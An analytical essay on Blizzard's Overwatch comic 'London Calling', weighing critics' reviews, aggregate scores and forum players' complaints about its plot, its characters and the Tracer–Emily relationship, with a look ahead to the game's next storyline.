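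The invasion reached the Underworld in a cooperative event that year. Blizzard's *Introducing our most exciting season yet... Overwatch 2* invited players to escort an armed robot "on a mission to save Iggy and the rest of the Omnic Underworld". Iggy, who had earlier stopped a war by talking, now needed rescue. The event is weak evidence of what became of her, because Blizzard did not hold such missions to strict canon, according to Well-Played's *Overwatch 2 Invasion reveal livestream is chock full of PvE details* (2023).

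Blizzard then cancelled the rest of the campaign, with Null Sector's captives still missing, and spent 2026 on a story about Talon that ended in November. *What Overwatch Learned About Its Own Story In 2026* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the game's director, Aaron Keller, said the next story would open with "probably the best cinematic" since the game's launch.

A trailer on 3 December introduced Hudson, an omnic detective in New York searching for his partner, Rigby, one of the omnics Null Sector abducted. Shepard (2026) wrote in *Damn, It's Nice To Be Getting Proper Overwatch Cinematics Again* that Blizzard seemed to be returning to the cancelled storyline. Perry (2026), in *Overwatch's New Hero Trailer Teases the 2027 Storyline Players Have Been Waiting*, was certain that Ramattra would be back, but that is a guess based on the trailer, not an announcement. Four days later, Jude Stacey,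 a senior narrative designer, said in an interview in Shepard's *How Noir Films, New York City, And A Critical Role Star Helped* (2026) that a detective was a great fit to "introduce what we have coming next".

Hudson takes Iggy's embrace of human culture further. Blizzard modelled him on Humphrey Bogart's film detectives, and his trench coat is part of his body. The art director, Dion Rogers, said omnics can choose such frames when they decide on a profession "or who they want to be". Hudson is also an omnic searching for other omnics, whereas in *London Calling* a human hero does most of the saving. But he is investigating a crime by Null Sector, and a story about omnics wronged by other omnics could easily leave out the shops, the police and the law that Kace complained about.

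## What reviewers and players thought

Most professional critics reviewed only the first issue, which they generally liked, so few wrote about later events such as Kace's defeat or Iggy's broadcast. The players who discussed the finished series on Blizzard's forum were much less happy, and their worst complaints were about the last three issues.

### Reviews of the first issue

Critics who liked issue 1 liked it mostly for Tracer. Cordas, who gave it 8 out of 10, had worried that a tie-in would lose the charm of a game world he loved, but he called the issue "a shocking delight from start to finish". He found Tracer's home life with Emily warm, with a hint of regret about the life she had given up. Hartford thought Tamaki had captured Tracer's cheerfulness exactly. In an excerpt on the review aggregator Comic Book Roundup, Connor Casey of ComicBook.com, who had never cared much about Overwatch's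 plot, found her "as endearing as ever".

Reviewers gave the art much of the credit. Cordas described Tracer's movement flowing across the panels and sometimes off the page. Hepplewhite, in Bleeding Cool, had expected Tarr to draw speed well because she had already drawn *Motor Crush*, a racing comic. Hartford also liked how the colours set the mood of the bright streets, Tracer's flat and the Underworld.

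GeekTyrant's reviewer was less impressed, finding the art good but no scenes memorable, just Tracer "walking around London, talking to people and jumping around". Jeremy Thomas of 411Mania, who gave the issue 6.5, called the visuals a bit uneven. Issue 2 gave Tarr more action to draw, and Gayming Magazine praised its "thrilling seven-page battle" between Tracer and Widowmaker.

Sceptical reviewers mainly complained that the story told fans what they already knew. GeekTyrant's reviewer said that befriending a few omnics didn't develop Tracer's character, because players had long known she sympathised with them. Mike Chandler of Big Comic Page found the issue "perfectly serviceable" and was glad to see Tracer happy for once, but wrote, "We basically knew everything about this comic without reading it." He thought Blizzard should have published it before the game came out. Fans had been waiting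 a year for news of the sequel's story, so he called it "the right comic at the wrong time". He thought the later issues already online added only "small background events". These include Mondatta's murder, but fans had already seen that in the short "Alive".

Both sceptics also said Blizzard had neglected the story of Zenyatta, the robot monk. A comic about him could have shown prejudice from an omnic's point of view throughout, and fans would have learned something new. But Tracer was the face of the game, and Blizzard presumably hoped to reach people who knew none of the other characters.

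It isn't clear that the issue worked for newcomers. Marcus Orchard of Sequential Planet gave it 7.8 but saw little in it for anyone who wasn't already a fan. Sum, in *Blizzard's Overwatch Rides a Dark Horse!*, loved the look of the comic but suggested that non-gamers might need a prologue. Sum's review supports that suggestion, because it describes Tracer as a cop, when the police in this story are among the omnics' worst enemies. Chandler got confused even though he plays the game. His review places Mondatta's murder before the events of issue 1, when it happens in issue 2, which lends some support to his complaint that Overwatch's timeline is a mess. Tamaki had 23 pages in which to give newcomers the history they needed without giving fans more than they wanted.

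Hepplewhite wrote that it was "difficult to imagine a fan of the video game becoming unhappy" with the issue, but two fans, the reviewers for GeekTyrant and Big Comic Page, were already mildly unhappy with it.

### What the scores can show

Comic Book Roundup gives the series 6.7 out of 10, based on 11 scored reviews. Six of them cover issue 1, which averages 7.6. Issues 2, 3 and 4 have one review each, with scores of 6.0, 6.0 and 8.0. Issue 5 averages 5.9 from two reviews.

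The overall score of 6.7 matches the average of the five issue scores, so the single review of issue 2 counts for as much as all six reviews of issue 1. Averaging the 11 reviews directly gives a higher score, about 7.0. Both averages are valid, but the 6.7 depends mostly on the five reviews of issues 2 to 5. Only one of the site's readers rated the series, which is too few to show which score is more representative.

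The fall from 7.6 to 5.9 is also weaker evidence of a decline than it looks, because no critic scored both the first issue and the last. ComicBook.com reviewed both, but Casey gave the first an 8 and a different reviewer, Patrick Cavanaugh, gave the last a 6. Casey's own scores dropped to 6 for issue 3 and returned to 8 for issue 4. With so few reviews, one critic's taste can easily move an issue's score by a point or two.

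Critics were fairly mild about the later issues. Casey found issue 3 more intriguing than what came before "even if the plot didn't advance by much", according to a review quoted by Comic Book Roundup. The remark is odd, since police fire on a protest and an omnic dies in that issue, but Casey may have meant that the quarrel between Kace and Tracer had not moved on. Casey thought issue 4 raised the tension. The two reviews of the finale, also excerpted by Comic Book Roundup, are more positive than their scores. Multiversity Comics gave it 5.8 and saw "underlying flaws", but called it a good story. Cavanaugh gave it 6.0 and wrote that devout fans were "sure to appreciate the conclusion" and the emotion and complexity it added to the game's world.

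### What committed fans objected to

Devoted fans on Blizzard's forum disliked the conclusion. The player who opened the thread *London Calling - Thoughts of the full series* thought the comic started well and got worse with every chapter. They found issue 1 a decent introduction and issue 2 okay, though about half of it seemed to go over Tracer's origin, the Uprising and other things fans had already seen. They thought the serious problems began in issue 3.

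The player's biggest problem was with Iggy, who seemed to swing between hating humans, along with their music, and talking reasonably to Tracer, with no visible reason for the change. Iggy does have reasons, including two deaths and Kace's fake assassination attempt, and a grieving person might well waver. The player allowed for that, but thought that if Tamaki meant to show an inner conflict, it didn't come across. In issue 4, for example, Iggy calls Lizzy and tries to tell her something about Kace, but keeps breaking off. Even after rereading the issue, the player couldn't tell what she meant to say. Iggy also makes the call before the shot that is supposed to make her doubt Kace, although she ended the previous issue on his side.

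Confusion about how Iggy changed her mind matters more than an ordinary muddle in the plot. Her broadcast in issue 5 is persuasive because she once shared the beliefs of Kace's followers and gave them up. Readers who can't follow how that happened have less reason to think anyone else would do the same.

The player was also annoyed by Tracer's chronal accelerator, which seemed to break whenever it was convenient for the plot. It gets her home after the fight with Widowmaker, fails on the way to the protest and then leaves her paralysed in the street. Winston's temporary repair seems to last about an hour. The paralysis didn't fit earlier stories, which showed her slipping out of time in a different way. Just before Tracer shields Iggy, someone shouts a warning about the device, but it then works perfectly. This last complaint is slightly unfair, because the fault does stop her from rewinding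 the wound. Still, she recovers a few pages later, and the player saw no stakes.

Another player went through the mysteries that Tamaki set up and then solved almost at once. Issue 3 hides the face of the omnic who helps Tracer, but she is Lizzy, whom readers have already met. Kace's sniper appears only in silhouette, though the sniper's identity doesn't affect the plot. Tracer resolves the cliffhanger about Iggy with a single "blink", a short dash familiar to anyone who has played the game. A serial has to bring readers back a month later, so some of this is normal, but the player thought these scenes had used up pages that the ending needed. The criticism is convincing, because the last issue has to fit the rescue, the broadcast, the shooting, the surgery and Winston's explanations into an issue of ordinary length.

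Some players also thought the whole project was a mistake. One compared it to the filler episodes of an anime series, which pass the time until the main plot resumes, and would have preferred a story about almost any other period of Tracer's life. Another found the story meaningless and said the only real news in it was that the number of omnics is fixed, but liked the omnics' burials, calling them "pretty metal".

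Some players defended the early issues. One said the first two finally gave the Underworld an identity and clarified the order of events around Mondatta's death. Another thought they had started to build up Tracer and her world, until Iggy's accusation at the end of issue 2. These players largely agreed with the professional critics about issue 1. Players and critics disagreed most about issue 4. Casey scored it as highly as the first, while players in the thread saw it as part of the collapse.

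The thread is a small sample of unusually committed fans. One had compiled a timeline of the Overwatch story, and another was writing fan fiction about Tracer. The player with the timeline would have forgiven the last issue if it had even mentioned a gauntlet from the game's first animated short. Most people who read a free comic wouldn't notice the omission, and they might not care how the accelerator works. But readers don't need to know the lore to notice that a main character's motives are hard to follow or that the ending is rushed.

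The players weren't looking for a reason to dislike the comic. The one who opened the thread named three older Overwatch comics as favourites and worried that if this one sold badly, Blizzard would conclude that nobody wanted any more.

### Whether Tamaki was the right writer

One player blamed Blizzard's choice of Tamaki as the author. Blizzard had also hired Nicky Drayden and Lyndsay Ely to write Overwatch novels, and both had already published books on similar subjects. Drayden's *The Prey of Gods* features a girl and her robot in South Africa, and Ely's *Gunslinger Girl* is about a teenage sharpshooter in the American West. The player saw nothing about racial oppression in Tamaki's earlier work and suggested David Cage instead, who wrote and directed *Detroit: Become Human*, a game about conflict between androids and humans.

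The player who answered knew Tamaki's work much better. Tamaki had written about racism and queer teenagers, had written superheroes for Marvel and DC, and had already worked with Dark Horse on comics based on the *Tomb Raider* games and the Pixar film *Onward*. To this player, she looked like an excellent choice for a young-adult comic about a lesbian superhero. But the player still thought something had gone "very wrong in the writers room" and was sorry that some of the best art in any Overwatch comic had come with some of the worst writing.

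The player who opened the thread agreed that qualifications weren't the issue. Andrew Robinson had written two Overwatch comics this player admired, *Mission Statement* and *Legacy*, and had then co-written *Searching*, which rivaled *London Calling* as the worst. If the same writer can produce both good and bad comics, past credits don't predict much. Nobody in the thread knew how much of the plot Tamaki had been free to choose, so it is hard to say how much she is to blame.

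### Tracer and Emily

Gayming Magazine welcomed the comic because Blizzard hadn't played down Tracer's relationship with Emily after the reaction to *Reflections*. Tracer's coming out in that comic had drawn homophobic abuse online, and it was unavailable in Russia because one panel of the couple kissing broke the country's law against LGBTQ+ "propaganda". In issue 1 of *London Calling*, Emily appears regularly, the couple spend an evening watching a film, and a man in the background mentions his husband. The magazine enjoyed this as a small act of defiance, though it admitted that Russians couldn't get the new comic either. It liked issue 2 even more because Emily had more to do, and it hoped to see more of what it called a "touching, healthy, and supportive relationship".

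On the forum, the player who opened the thread argued that Tracer's relationship with Emily made no difference to the story, and that every event would happen the same way if Emily were "a man named Emile". In the player's view, omnics suffer because they are omnics, and a subplot about sexuality would have cluttered a comic that already dropped too many plotlines. The player added that Tracer and Iggy didn't need another bond because they already had music in common.

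Tamaki's defender agreed that Emily was replaceable but blamed the writing. The player said Tamaki could have used their sexuality to give Tracer and the omnic music lovers something in common, or used some of the five issues to make Emily more than a "paper-thin love interest". The player thought the most interesting fact readers learn about Emily is that she owns the flat. The player answered the complaint about clutter by saying that plots are made of relationships: "You don't read about Tracer to learn how her pulse bomb works". Others in the thread had wanted that sort of detail about Tracer's accelerator.

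Each of them has a point. In a future where nobody minds whom Tracer loves, a girlfriend should be as unremarkable as a boyfriend, and Gayming liked the film night partly because it was so ordinary. Blizzard would also have found it hard to link Tracer's sexuality to the omnics' exclusion without putting homophobia into its future London, since nobody there excludes her for it. But Emily didn't have to be dull. She has watched the newspapers turn against omnics and remembers when things were better, so she could have told readers a lot about how ordinary Londoners came to accept the change.

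Tamaki's defender also thought Emily was so thin a character that people could easily overlook that she was Tracer's girlfriend, "in this very thread, even". Earlier in the thread, the fan-fiction writer had described a story in which Tracer is shot and Emily, her "roommate", comes to the hospital, and someone had replied, "her girlfriend Emily".
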